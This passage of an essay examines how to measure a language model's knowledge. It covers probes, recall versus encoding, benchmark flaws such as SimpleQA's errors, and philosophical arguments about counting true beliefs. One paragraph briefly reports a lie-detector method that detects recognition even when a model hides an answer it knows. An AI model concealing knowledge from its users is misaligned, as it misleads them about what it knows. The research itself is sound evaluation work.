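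Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several notions of truth, each tied to a type of task. If so, probes fail Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard. Filling B would require a separate probe for each domain, and a difference in overlap between law and chemistry might only reflect a difference between the two probes. Gekhman and colleagues train and test on the same four relations, which avoids this problem without solving it.

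Later work has raised doubts about probes even within a single task. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that in the usual setting, where the model writes its own answers, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible answer did as well as probes or better. It also found that crude automatic marking created a signal that the probes could detect. Such marking is more of a problem for Orgad and colleagues, who marked most of their datasets with simple rules, than for Gekhman and colleagues, who used a model as the judge and checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand.

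The same work did find some concealed knowledge in a task that ruled out clues in the answer's wording. An ant walks around a grid, and the model has to judge whether a statement about the ant's final position is true. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's output 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, so there was almost no concealed knowledge to find.

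Stronger evidence comes from changing what the model knows. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among decoys and looks for a stronger response to it. The adapted method uses a model's internal activity to identify which of several candidate answers the model recognises. Across eight models, it was 70–87% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew. After unlearning, which is training meant to remove a piece of knowledge, recognition fell to the level seen for a question the model had never been able to answer. A probe that had only learned the task would presumably have kept working after unlearning.

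None of this separates what a model believes from what is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the general point that if two things always coincide in a probe's training examples, the probe may track either, and only cases where they differ can show which. To separate belief from truth, an examiner therefore needs a model with false beliefs, and the falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted are the obvious test. If the model did believe them, the methods that could still distinguish most of them from truths failed to detect its beliefs. A probe like that would leave false beliefs out of B and so overstate belief accuracy.

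A probe can also score only the answers someone has thought to give it. Some newer tools instead translate internal activity directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward a faithful description. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked the findings with other methods. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that inspecting internal activity is becoming more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

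### Encoding and recall

Researchers can also look for unstated facts without examining a model's internal activity. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders can't see, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They reasoned that a model should produce a fact most easily in the context where it probably learned it, so they gave each model the original Wikipedia text, cut off just before the answer, and asked it to continue. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. They say a model *encodes* a fact if, without reasoning first, it gets more than half of its gradable answers right in at least one version.

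To *know* the fact, a model has to pass the same threshold on four ordinary questions. Two ask for the object (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two ask for the subject (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The researchers asked these questions with and without "thinking", their term for reasoning before the answer, and sorted each fact into one of five profiles:

- Encoding failure: the model neither encodes the fact nor knows it.
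- Recall failure: it encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking.
- Direct recall: it encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: it encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- Inference without encoding: it fails the encoding test but knows the fact with thinking, perhaps by working it out from other facts.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, and 11–12% even with thinking. Smaller models more often failed to encode a fact at all. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% for the 1-billion-parameter version to 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

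Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from how the researchers count. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to encode a fact, but all four to know it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. Real results aren't independent, and the counting rule can't explain the whole gap. Even when the researchers counted just the two questions that ask for the object, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it encoded. Still, the description "encodes 98% and can't recall a third" may overstate the failure of memory.

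Recall failures were more common for facts from obscure pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% from the popular pages and 63.3% from the obscure ones. Questions that asked for the subject were also harder, and GPT-5 fell to 74% on them. The extra difficulty disappeared in multiple choice, so the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

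Calderon and colleagues suggest that some facts that only a probe seems able to find might come out in words if the prompt resembled the training text in which they first appeared. Their own encoding test may instead overstate what a model encodes, because a hundred words of context may help the model guess. They tried to select answers that the context didn't give away.

### What reasoning recovers

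In the models built to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model encoded but couldn't recall directly, and only 5–20% of the facts it didn't encode. Both figures use the same strict rule, so the difference suggests that thinking mostly helps models retrieve facts they already encode. Thinking helped most where direct recall was worst. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall by 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

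Reasoning can help a model answer a question like where Oasis first played, even though there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for this. The first is that reasoning gives the model extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The benefit shrank when the filler became too long, and it never matched that of real reasoning.

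The second reason is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. The researchers extracted the facts the model had mentioned in its reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as a short list with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. But the model sometimes invented related facts, and its final answer was then more likely to be wrong. Reasoning can therefore add false beliefs to B as well as true ones.

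A model may need several hundred words of reasoning to name a venue, but most of that reasoning seems to be remembering. People are in a similar position when a name is on the tip of their tongue, and we would normally say they knew it all along. This complicates Kaplan and Schubert's distinction between what a machine already believes and what it has to work out.

### One model, several belief sets

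A single model therefore has several belief sets, depending on how the examiner is allowed to elicit them. For the best models that Calderon and colleagues tested, coverage of the same facts was roughly two-thirds for direct answers, 85% with reasoning and over 95% with the original passage as a prompt. In a large domain, these differences amount to thousands of facts, although the weights are the same throughout. The sets are not fully nested, because with reasoning a model correctly answers questions about a few facts that fail the encoding test. A probe would give another set, which would depend on the probe's training data and score threshold.

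Which of these sets counts as the model's beliefs depends partly on the theory of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein's fourth standard requires a belief to influence what the model does. Under that standard, it is doubtful that a model believes a fact that a probe ranks first but the model never produces in 1,000 attempts. The probe's set has a better claim to count as beliefs if a model only has to represent a fact as true to believe it.

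The purpose of the score can usually determine which set to use. Someone choosing a chatbot that answers instantly needs the direct set, while someone who will let it reason needs the larger one. A developer worried that a model might reveal sensitive information should use the widest set available, because an unusual prompt may draw out a fact that ordinary questions don't.

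## Deciding which facts the system should know

Defining the truth set T takes as many decisions as defining the belief set. An examiner has to choose a domain, list its facts and get each one right.

Engineers found this fairly easy for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions using rules drawn from interviews with the specialist. *Validating Underlying Knowledge*, a handbook chapter on testing such systems, calls a knowledge base semantically complete if it bases its decisions on all the information the expert considers relevant. Its example of an incomplete one gives investment advice using only the client's risk tolerance and spare income. The rules never contradict each other and always produce an answer, but they ignore the client's age and debts. By this standard, T is whatever the expert considers relevant, except for anything that thorough testing shows the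 system can work without.

Because one expert may be wrong, the chapter recommends asking several. The engineers hide the item they want to check among other true/false questions, so that the experts can't tell which answer the knowledge base contains. If the experts were only tossing coins, all N of them would call the item true with probability 1/2ᴺ. Four unanimous experts therefore give a "confidence level" of 1 − 1/16, or 94%, and seven give more than 99%. These figures are too high because experts can also agree by sharing a mistake, as seven doctors would if they had all learned the same error from one textbook.

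Experts can also belong to rival schools. One of the chapter's suggestions for this case is to choose the school that gets better results and keep the other out of the knowledge base. The contents of T then depend on which school the engineers choose.

### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph, such as the one used to build the LAMA test, is a much larger ready-made truth set. Each fact is a triple, such as (Marie Curie, won award, Nobel Prize in Physics), so the facts are easy to count. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, has more than 100 million items. But *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) points out that such graphs usually contain only a small part of the truth and don't indicate which part.

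They measure the gap by comparing a graph with an imaginary ideal one that contains every true statement about the domain. Recall is the share of the ideal graph's statements that the real graph contains, so it is the graph's own coverage. If Curie received 37 awards and the graph lists two, its recall for her awards is 2/37, or 5.4%. (The example is invented. Whenever the researchers printed a real gap, helpful readers filled it.)

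An examiner who uses a graph as T has to decide what a missing triple means. Under the closed-world assumption, anything absent from the graph is false, which is reasonable for a company's employee list or a university's student register. Under the open-world assumption, anything absent is unknown, which suits Wikidata better. If the graph has no triple about Australian citizenship for Curie, the closed-world answer to "Was she an Australian citizen?" is "no" and the open-world answer is "unknown". But under the open-world assumption, a graph containing only positive statements can never show that a belief is false. Adding negative statements helps only a little, since the number of true negative statements about Curie is practically unlimited.

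The choice of facts can change a score greatly. Suppose Curie received 37 awards, and a machine believes she received 33 specific awards and is right about 30 of them. The graph lists only two awards, and the machine knows both.

| Truth set | Overlap | Coverage | Belief accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 37 awards | 30 | 81% | 91% |
| The two listed awards, closed world | 2 | 100% | 6% |
| The two listed awards, open world | at least 2 | unknown | between 6% and 100% |

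The closed-world score counts 28 true beliefs as errors and leaves out the seven awards missing from the machine's beliefs. More generally, if a graph contains a share c of the truths, and its gaps are unrelated to what the machine knows, measured belief accuracy is c times the true accuracy. A machine that made no mistakes would score 80% against a graph that was 80% complete. In practice the loss is probably smaller, because graphs and language models both tend to lack obscure facts.

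Razniewski and colleagues describe several compromises. The partial completeness assumption treats a list as complete if it has at least one entry. This works well for birthplaces but would fail for Curie's awards. Other methods predict which lists are complete from clues, such as whether the number of entries has stopped changing. Combining clues gave F1 scores of 90–100% for nine of the ten relations tested. The exception was spouses, because it is hard to tell from a graph whether someone has remarried.

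Researchers can also estimate how many entries are missing without finding them. A biologist who marks seven fish, and finds the next day that 40% of a new catch have marks, can estimate that the pond holds 7/0.4, or about 17 fish. For Wikidata, researchers treat each edit as a catch. If a graph contains D members of a class, and f of the n members in a sample of edits appear only once, the estimated total is D / (1 − f/n). With 1,000 physicists in the graph and a quarter of the sample appearing once, the estimate is 1,333. Such estimates converged on the right number for five of the eight classes tested. An examiner can use them to correct the denominator of coverage, but not to check whether a particular belief is true.

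Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked some of the claims against Wikipedia and a selection of other websites. In a random sample, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims and could not settle 30.5%, leaving about 1% refuted. The undecided claims may be obscure facts or plausible inventions, so belief accuracy could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. A closed-world examiner would count all the undecided claims as false and arrive at the lower figure.

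### Changing, vague and contested facts

A language model learns from text that its developer collected before a cutoff date, and some facts change after that date. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) lists reported cutoffs of October 2023 for GPT-4o and September 2024 for GPT-5, while DeepSeek-V3.2 has no published cutoff. If GPT-4o, without web search, names Joe Biden as the president of the United States, its answer was true at its cutoff but has been false since January 2025.

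If T reflects the day of the test, the overlap can shrink even if the machine doesn't change. For example, a model that knew all 100 facts at its cutoff will have 90 true beliefs and ten false ones if ten of the facts later change. If T reflects each model's cutoff, models with different cutoffs are scored against different truth sets, which makes their scores harder to compare.

Test designers mostly avoid the problem of changing facts by putting dates into the questions. Cheng and colleagues accept only questions whose answers don't change or that specify a time, such as who was president in 1995. This keeps the reference answers true, but it leaves out a lot of what people want to know. A model could get every dated question right and still give last year's tax rates when asked for the current ones.

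Even a fixed fact may have several correct descriptions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, give the example of where Barack and Michelle Obama met. "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so the question writer has to specify the city or the company. Numbers raise the same difficulty. An automatic marker rejected one model's figure of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the reference answer was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues now generally allow a margin of about 5% for very large numbers and 1% for medium ones, and require an exact match for small counts. An answer of 2,010,000 visitors would now be marked correct, although it is more than 100,000 too low. The margin effectively determines whether T contains an exact number or a rough one.

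Other questions are vague and have no definite answer. Albert Einstein's hobbies included the violin, but Razniewski and colleagues ask whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count too. Similarly, the number of islands a country has depends on whether rocks count as islands. The examiner can settle such questions only by choosing a definition. A contested fact has an answer, but the evidence conflicts. Wei and colleagues found that two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Someone would have to look for better records to settle the date, since a definition would not help.

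Test designers usually drop both kinds of question. This makes the remaining reference answers more reliable, but it limits the truth set to settled matters. A medical system could score very well on such a test without being asked about the kind of case for which a patient seeks a second opinion.

### A domain that nobody specified

Engineers who build an automated investment adviser know what it is for, but a general language model has no comparable specification and learns from whatever text its developer gathered. The people who write the test therefore choose which facts the model should know, sometimes by accident. SimpleQA, the test that Wei and colleagues describe, had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues suspect that many similar questions came from the same person.

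Cheng and colleagues choose facts based on what users ask about, which is sensible for a consumer product but probably gives little weight to specialist knowledge. Saeed and Razniewski let the model's own output determine the topics, which reveals beliefs that no examiner would have thought to test. However, their method doesn't record the facts a model leaves out, so on its own it can estimate belief accuracy but not coverage.

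### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI published SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions, in 2024. Annotators wrote questions that had a single answer, would not go out of date and could be answered at the end of 2023. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first annotator's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the annotators' sources came from at least two websites.

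The questions also had to be difficult. For each one, the annotator looked at four answers from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. GPT-4o's score of 38.2% therefore does not mean that it knew 38.2% of the facts in any natural domain, because the annotators had excluded questions that all four answers got right. o1-preview had the best score at the time, 42.7%.

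Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions to check the reference answers. After excluding marking errors and the annotator's own mistakes, they found faults in 2.8% of the questions and estimated an error rate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. Others had two right answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

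If 3% of the questions are faulty, this hardly matters when models get 60% of them wrong, because the faulty questions could explain at most 5% of the apparent errors. But for a model that gets only 10% wrong, they could explain up to 30%.

Haas and colleagues revised the test in 2025 and recorded how each step affected the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Step | Questions left | F1 score |
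|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Keep one question per source document | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI developers' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Remove ambiguous questions and conflicting sources (non-numeric) | 1,117 | 56.1% |
| Remove conflicting sources (numeric) | 1,073 | 56.5% |
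| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

The revision discarded 3,326 questions, only 145 of them because of ambiguity or conflicting sources. Most of the revision concerned which facts a model should have to know. It removed 809 questions because of restricted sources, presumably because a developer that respected a website's restrictions might never have trained its model on the answer. Accepting a range of numbers raised Gemini's score by 1.9 points with the same model and questions.

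The 145 questions were 12% of those that remained at that stage, four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues had estimated. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Haas and colleagues looked for conflicts in a different way. But some increase is to be expected, because Haas and colleagues had earlier preferred questions that three leading models all got wrong, and several good models may get a question wrong because its reference answer is wrong.

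Gemini 2.5 Pro led the revised test when it came out, with an F1 score of 55.6% and coverage of 55.3%. Google DeepMind (December 2025) reported coverage of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the original SimpleQA, Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA*, a third-party tracker, lists 74.0% for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 in February 2026. Today's best models probably do better than these two, which are from earlier generations. Older and newer scores may not be comparable. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the revised test itself, withdrew its earlier results in August 2026, when it began telling models to guess if they were unsure, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools get nearly perfect results on the revised test.

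### Tests in which the reference answers were wrong

Mistakes in T are harder to catch when the questions are harder, because fewer people can check the answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The contributors supplied solutions that were not publicly available. The organisers asked for numerical answers that a model could not easily guess, which also avoided arguments about whether two formulas were equivalent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems when it could search the web and run code, and 46 without web search.

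The researchers had initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected them, all of those answers turned out to be right. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many such problems there were, but if there were four, Astra would have scored 90% instead of 98% against the uncorrected solutions. The one remaining failure is also debatable. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the researchers acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the terms in the question.

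This is strong evidence that leading experts' reference answers can be less reliable than a model's, but weaker evidence that the corrected answers contain no mistakes. Disagreements with Astra prompted the extra checks, so a mistake that Astra and an expert both made would have looked like a correct answer. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

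Older physics tests had much worse problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine 308 apparent errors on six tests, mostly by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of these, 194 were due to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 were correct answers that the marker had failed to recognise, and only 19 were the model's mistakes. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and received no credit because the reference answer was the equivalent √6P/18. Another question asked for the energy of a quantum system without specifying which convention to use, although the choice changes the answer by a factor of four.

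On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, correction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. The gain is less impressive than it looks because the auditors examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in a separate run, so faulty questions on which it happened to match the reference answer stayed in. The auditors dropped 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. If the model had also failed all 86 in the scored run, dropping them alone would have raised its score to about 82%.

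The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test on the theory of solids and other condensed matter, is more convincing. Auditors checked all 50 questions, not just the ones the model had failed, and they repaired 29 and dropped only one. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same marking procedure.

### Whether the test measures truth or agreement

These cases support the more general objection that a reference answer is only what some person, committee or website's editors believe. An examiner who compares the machine's beliefs with a list of such answers measures |B ∩ E|, where E is the set of the examiner's own beliefs, and calls the result knowledge.

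Errors in the reference answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose a machine is right on a share a of the questions and the reference answers are right on a share r. If their errors are independent and two wrong answers never match, the machine's score is a × r. A machine that is right 99% of the time would then score 89% against reference answers that are 90% right. A second machine that copied the reference answers would score 100%, although only 90% of its answers would be true. Copying is a realistic worry, since Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct was exposed to SimpleQA Verified in training.

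The objection that a score only measures agreement with the examiner makes little practical difference for a question like the capital of Australia, because the examiner is almost certainly right. It matters most when the machine knows more than the examiner. Nobody can compare a belief with the facts except by gathering more evidence, but some reference answers rest on evidence that could have proved the examiner wrong. A score based on those answers measures more than agreement.

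An independent record is one source of such evidence. If two annotators are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, and their wrong answers match one time in ten, they will agree on a false answer only once in 4,000 questions. Real sources are rarely so independent. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, and other websites may repeat its content. Independent evidence works best where records arise separately, as when two laboratories measure the same boiling point or a birth certificate matches a school register. A second physicist can also check a calculation by deriving the result in another way or running a simulation.

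Mathematics allows a stronger check. In a formal proof language such as Lean, a computer verifies that every step follows from the ones before it, so the result doesn't depend on whether any expert believes the theorem. This works even when nobody knew the answer beforehand. Chandra and colleagues cite two open problems that AI agents solved in 2026: the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a conjecture about percolation. Both solutions have formal proofs. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. The same method works for logic and some properties of computer programs, but not for most other domains. For example, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations can't establish how accurately they describe real water.

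The examiner can also ask about something that nobody knows yet and wait for the outcome. This suits weather, elections and the results of planned experiments. The machine answers before there is an expert answer to copy, and the outcome may contradict the examiner's expectations as well as the machine's answer. But this method is slow, and it can't be used for most of history, where at best another document may turn up.

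In a few domains, the record largely makes the fact true. A student is enrolled because the university has registered them, and a country is a member of the United Nations because the organisation has admitted it. The closed-world assumption is reasonable there, and the objection is weak. An examiner can get similar certainty by inventing facts and training a model on them, but learns nothing about the model's knowledge of the real world.

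None of these methods helps much with the interpretation of a poem, the causes of the First World War or a legal question on which courts disagree. An examiner can still ask a panel of specialists for reference answers, but the score is then better described as agreement with that panel.

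## Whether true beliefs can be counted

Even if every reference answer is correct, |B ∩ T| is a number only if true beliefs can be counted. Treanor argues against counting them on grounds of infinity, what makes something one belief, and the size of different truths. Treanor calls some of these objections fatal and others merely suggestive, without labelling each one. The argument from infinity is evidently meant to be fatal, because Treanor later calls it decisive. The doubts about what makes something one belief are only suggestive, since Treanor leaves them unresolved. The argument about size seems meant to be fatal too, but it depends on an intuition about who knows more.

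### Infinitely many truths

Two infinite sets have the same number of members if we can pair off their members with none left over. The whole numbers from 1 upwards pair off with those from 101 upwards (1 with 101, 2 with 102, and so on), so removing the first hundred numbers leaves as many as before. Some theories of the mind imply that everyone has infinitely many beliefs, such as that 2 is more than 1, that 3 is more than 1, and so on. If each person's true beliefs can be paired off with the whole numbers, everyone has equally many, and counting them can't show that one person knows more than another.

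Treanor doesn't rely on this, because many philosophers think a person has only finitely many beliefs. But most of them accept that there are infinitely many truths. In that case, Treanor was ignorant of infinitely many truths at the age of ten and is ignorant of just as many now. The adult is plainly less ignorant than the child, so the number of unknown truths can't measure ignorance.

Treanor applies this to knowledge by imagining a person's "epistemic complement", a being who knows exactly the truths that the person doesn't. The child's complement knows more than the adult's, because the child knows less than the adult. Yet both complements know the same infinite number of truths, so the difference in how much they know can't be a difference in number.

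A defender of counting could reply that our intuitions about who knows more come from finite cases and are unreliable here. Treanor, in *Atoms and Knowledge*, likens the complements to slices of a pie. A quarter of a pie has as many points as the other three quarters but is still smaller. This shows that two sets with equally many members can differ in another kind of size, but not that truths have such a size. We can also rank two people without counting if one knows everything the other knows and more. Treanor thinks such cases are too rare to help, since adults have forgotten some of what they knew at ten.

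This argument doesn't affect a score on a fixed, finite list. On the earlier list of 100 facts, machine A knew 40 and machine C knew 60, so their complements would know 60 and 40, which is the right order. The argument matters only if the examiner wants to say how much a machine knows overall, or about a subject with infinitely many facts, such as arithmetic. Any finite number of known facts is then a zero share of the truth set, so all machines that know finitely many facts have the same coverage, zero.

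### What counts as one belief

The philosopher Michael Williams, whom Treanor quotes, believes that his dog is in the garden. Are his beliefs that it isn't in the house, the basement or Siberia separate beliefs, or are they part of the first one? Williams compares counting beliefs to counting the drops in a bucket of water. Donald Davidson likewise wrote that "there is no useful way to count beliefs".

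One difficulty in counting beliefs is deciding when two beliefs are the same. Treanor is more interested in the separate question of whether anything is exactly one belief. We can ask whether the gold in a ring is the same gold that was once in a coin, but it makes no sense to ask how many golds there are. The logician Gottlob Frege held that a concept has a finite number only if it separates the things it applies to in a definite way and doesn't allow them to be divided arbitrarily. "Letter in the word 'three'" passes this test because it picks out five things, and no part of a letter is another letter. "Red" fails because we can cut a red cloth into any number of pieces that are all red.

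Treanor suspects that "believed by Treanor" is more like "red". Take the belief that ice floats on water because it is less dense than water. It contains the thoughts that ice is less dense than water, that anything less dense than water floats on it, and that ice floats. These three and the original are four different thoughts, but someone who held only the original belief wouldn't believe exactly four things, because the thoughts overlap. Beliefs also seem to depend on other beliefs. Nobody could believe that there is milk in the refrigerator without believing a good deal about milk, refrigerators and what it means for one thing to be inside another. If having those other beliefs is part of having the first, a sentence marks off only a portion of what someone believes, and portions can vary in size.

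The obvious solution is to divide beliefs until they can't be divided any further, but Treanor can find no clear place to stop. "I am wearing a blue jacket" includes "I am wearing a jacket", which includes "I am wearing something", which includes the fact that one thing stands in some spatial relation to another. Bertrand Russell and the young Ludwig Wittgenstein had hoped for something like a complete division, with each truth built up from elementary ones. In *Truth and Epistemic Value*, Treanor adds that ordinary sentences don't contain all the detail that a full analysis would need. A tourist pamphlet that says a castle is made of sandstone doesn't also state everything that makes a rock sandstone.

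David Lewis gave a different reason for doubting that beliefs have units, which is that the mind may represent the world as a map does. A map of Melbourne may show that the suburb of Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, but any scrap of the map that shows this also shows something else, such as the suburbs' shapes or the street between them. Lewis concluded that "beliefs" is a bogus plural, like "the blues" or "the mumps". Robert Stalnaker replied that the word refers to what someone believes, not to whatever in the head represents it, so a single map can still give its owner many beliefs. Treanor accepts the distinction but thinks the difficulty returns, because it is no clearer what would make a piece of content exactly one proposition.

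This dispute applies well to language models because the same weights contribute to many different answers, which makes them more like a map than a list of sentences. If Lewis is right, the network may have no part that holds only one belief. If Stalnaker is right, this doesn't matter as long as we can count what the model believes.

Hu (2016), in *Why Do True Beliefs Differ in Epistemic Value?*, also defends counting. Hu argues that even if it may be unclear how many truths a sentence contains, how many of them a person believes is a psychological question. People often believe one thing without believing what follows from it, so Hu finds it easy to imagine two people with equally many true beliefs. This is a fair reply to the claim that anyone who holds a belief also believes everything that follows from it. It is less effective against the ice example, where the person believes all the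 overlapping thoughts and we still don't know how to count them.

A fixed list of questions avoids the problem by stipulating that each question is worth one point, whether or not anything in the mind or the network corresponds to it. The score then depends on how the examiner divides the facts into questions. Suppose a machine answers six of ten questions correctly. If the examiner splits one of those six into five smaller questions and the machine answers them all correctly, its score rises from 60% to 71%. If the examiner instead splits a question the machine missed, and the machine misses all five parts, its score falls to 43%.

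### Truths of different sizes

For the remaining argument, Treanor grants that truths are countable and that each person knows finitely many. Smith travels the world and learns everything in the 30-volume *Encyclopedia Britannica*, which is assumed to be entirely true. Jones spends his life in a windowless room, pulling out a crude tape measure again and again and remembering each reading, such as that it read between 55 and 56 inches on the 18,756,391st pull. Jones works fast enough to learn at least one truth for every elementary truth that Smith learns. By count, Jones knows at least as much as Smith, but Treanor thinks it obvious that Smith knows far more.

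The same can happen within one domain. *Perspectivalism About Knowledge and Error* (Treanor, 2019) gives an example in which Charlie knows that Edinburgh is the capital of Scotland, that it grew up around a castle and that it was the centre of the Scottish Enlightenment. Zachary knows equally many truths about the city, such as that Genghis Khan never visited it, that it wouldn't fit on the head of a pin and that it isn't the number 5. Zachary's facts are also true of the Andromeda galaxy, so they don't even show that Edinburgh is a city.

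These intuitions may not be about quantity, because Smith's and Charlie's facts are also more interesting and more useful. Philosophers have debated this issue in connection with veritism, the view that true belief is the only thing of basic value in inquiry. Critics object that memorising a telephone directory would then be as good as learning physics if it produced as many true beliefs. Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, replies that the objection wrongly assumes that every true sentence contains the same amount of truth. On this view, sentences vary so widely in how much truth they contain that counting them is a poor way to measure it. Gold miners prefer nuggets to dust because a nugget contains more gold, and we may likewise prefer physics because it contains more truth.

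Hu is unconvinced. The belief that oxygen is necessary for combustion is worth more than all the true beliefs about how many commas there are on each page of every book published since 1990, but it would be absurd to say that it contains as many true beliefs. And if a truth contains everything that follows from it, every truth contains infinitely many others. Treanor can answer that the amount of truth isn't the number of truths, but then has to explain what amount is. Pritchard also defends veritism, but rejects the version on which all true beliefs have equal value. Who is right makes little difference to the overlap measure, because they all accept that equal numbers of true beliefs can differ in worth. They disagree about whether to describe the difference as one of amount or of importance.

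Unlike the other two arguments, this one still applies to a finite list, because someone had to choose what went on it. Jones would score 100% and Smith zero on a list of tape-measure readings, and an encyclopaedia quiz would reverse their scores. Real tests have a milder form of this problem. Questions about Colombian municipalities made up 2.8% of SimpleQA, so memorising the founding dates would have raised a model's score as much as learning the same number of basic science facts.

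### Counting answers to a question

Habgood-Coote's *Knowing More (About Questions)*, the main published reply to Treanor, makes the choice of list part of the measure. He points out that "Dorcas knows more than Xenia" sounds incomplete until we hear what Dorcas knows more about. He therefore measures knowledge relative to a question, by counting how many of the question's complete answers a person can rule out.

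Suppose the question is who came to a party, and the only possible guests were Ann and Bob. There are four complete answers: neither came, only Ann came, only Bob came, or both did. Someone who knows that Ann came can rule out two of them. Someone who knows only that Bob came if Ann did can rule out one, that Ann came alone. The first person knows more, although each has learned one proposition. The units to count are therefore the complete answers to the question, which are usually finite in number, and some truths add more than others because they rule out more answers.

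With ten independent yes-or-no facts, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, complete answers. A machine that knows k of the facts can't yet rule out 2¹⁰⁻ᵏ of them. Knowing one fact rules out 512 answers and knowing five rules out 992, so the ranking is the same as when we count facts, but the steps are very uneven. The first fact removes half of the answers and the tenth removes only one. (Taking logarithms makes the steps equal, which is how measures of information in bits work.)

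The method works less well for comparing knowledge of different questions. Someone who has ruled out three of four answers to one question knows all there is to know about it, but counting the answers she has ruled out implies that she knows less about it than about a question on which she has ruled out 16 of 64. Habgood-Coote doesn't claim to handle such comparisons. He also considers two people who have each narrowed the number of planets to three possibilities, one to 7, 8 or 9 and the other to 9, 100 or 972. (The example assumes that Pluto is a planet, which makes nine the correct answer.) The first person seems to know more, and Habgood-Coote suggests that we have a further question in mind, such as whether there are fewer than 100 planets. When a question has infinitely many answers, such as which points in space and time contain an electron, he instead counts the individual facts a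 person knows.

His account doesn't settle whether Smith knows more than Jones overall. Jones knows more about what the tape measure read, and Smith knows more about almost everything else. Habgood-Coote doubts that this is much of a loss, because he sees little reason why anyone would need to know who knows more in general, as they might need to know who knows more about plumbing. That seems right for most uses of a test, but the examiner still has to decide which question to ask.

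### Distance and similarity

Treanor wants a measure that doesn't depend on the examiner's choice, and considers two that avoid counting. The first uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. It measures a person's knowledge by the world least like ours that is still compatible with what they know. The nearer that world is to ours, the more the person knows. Learning that Treanor's shirt has an even number of threads brings that world only slightly nearer. Learning that there are electrons brings it much nearer, because a world without electrons would be very different from ours.

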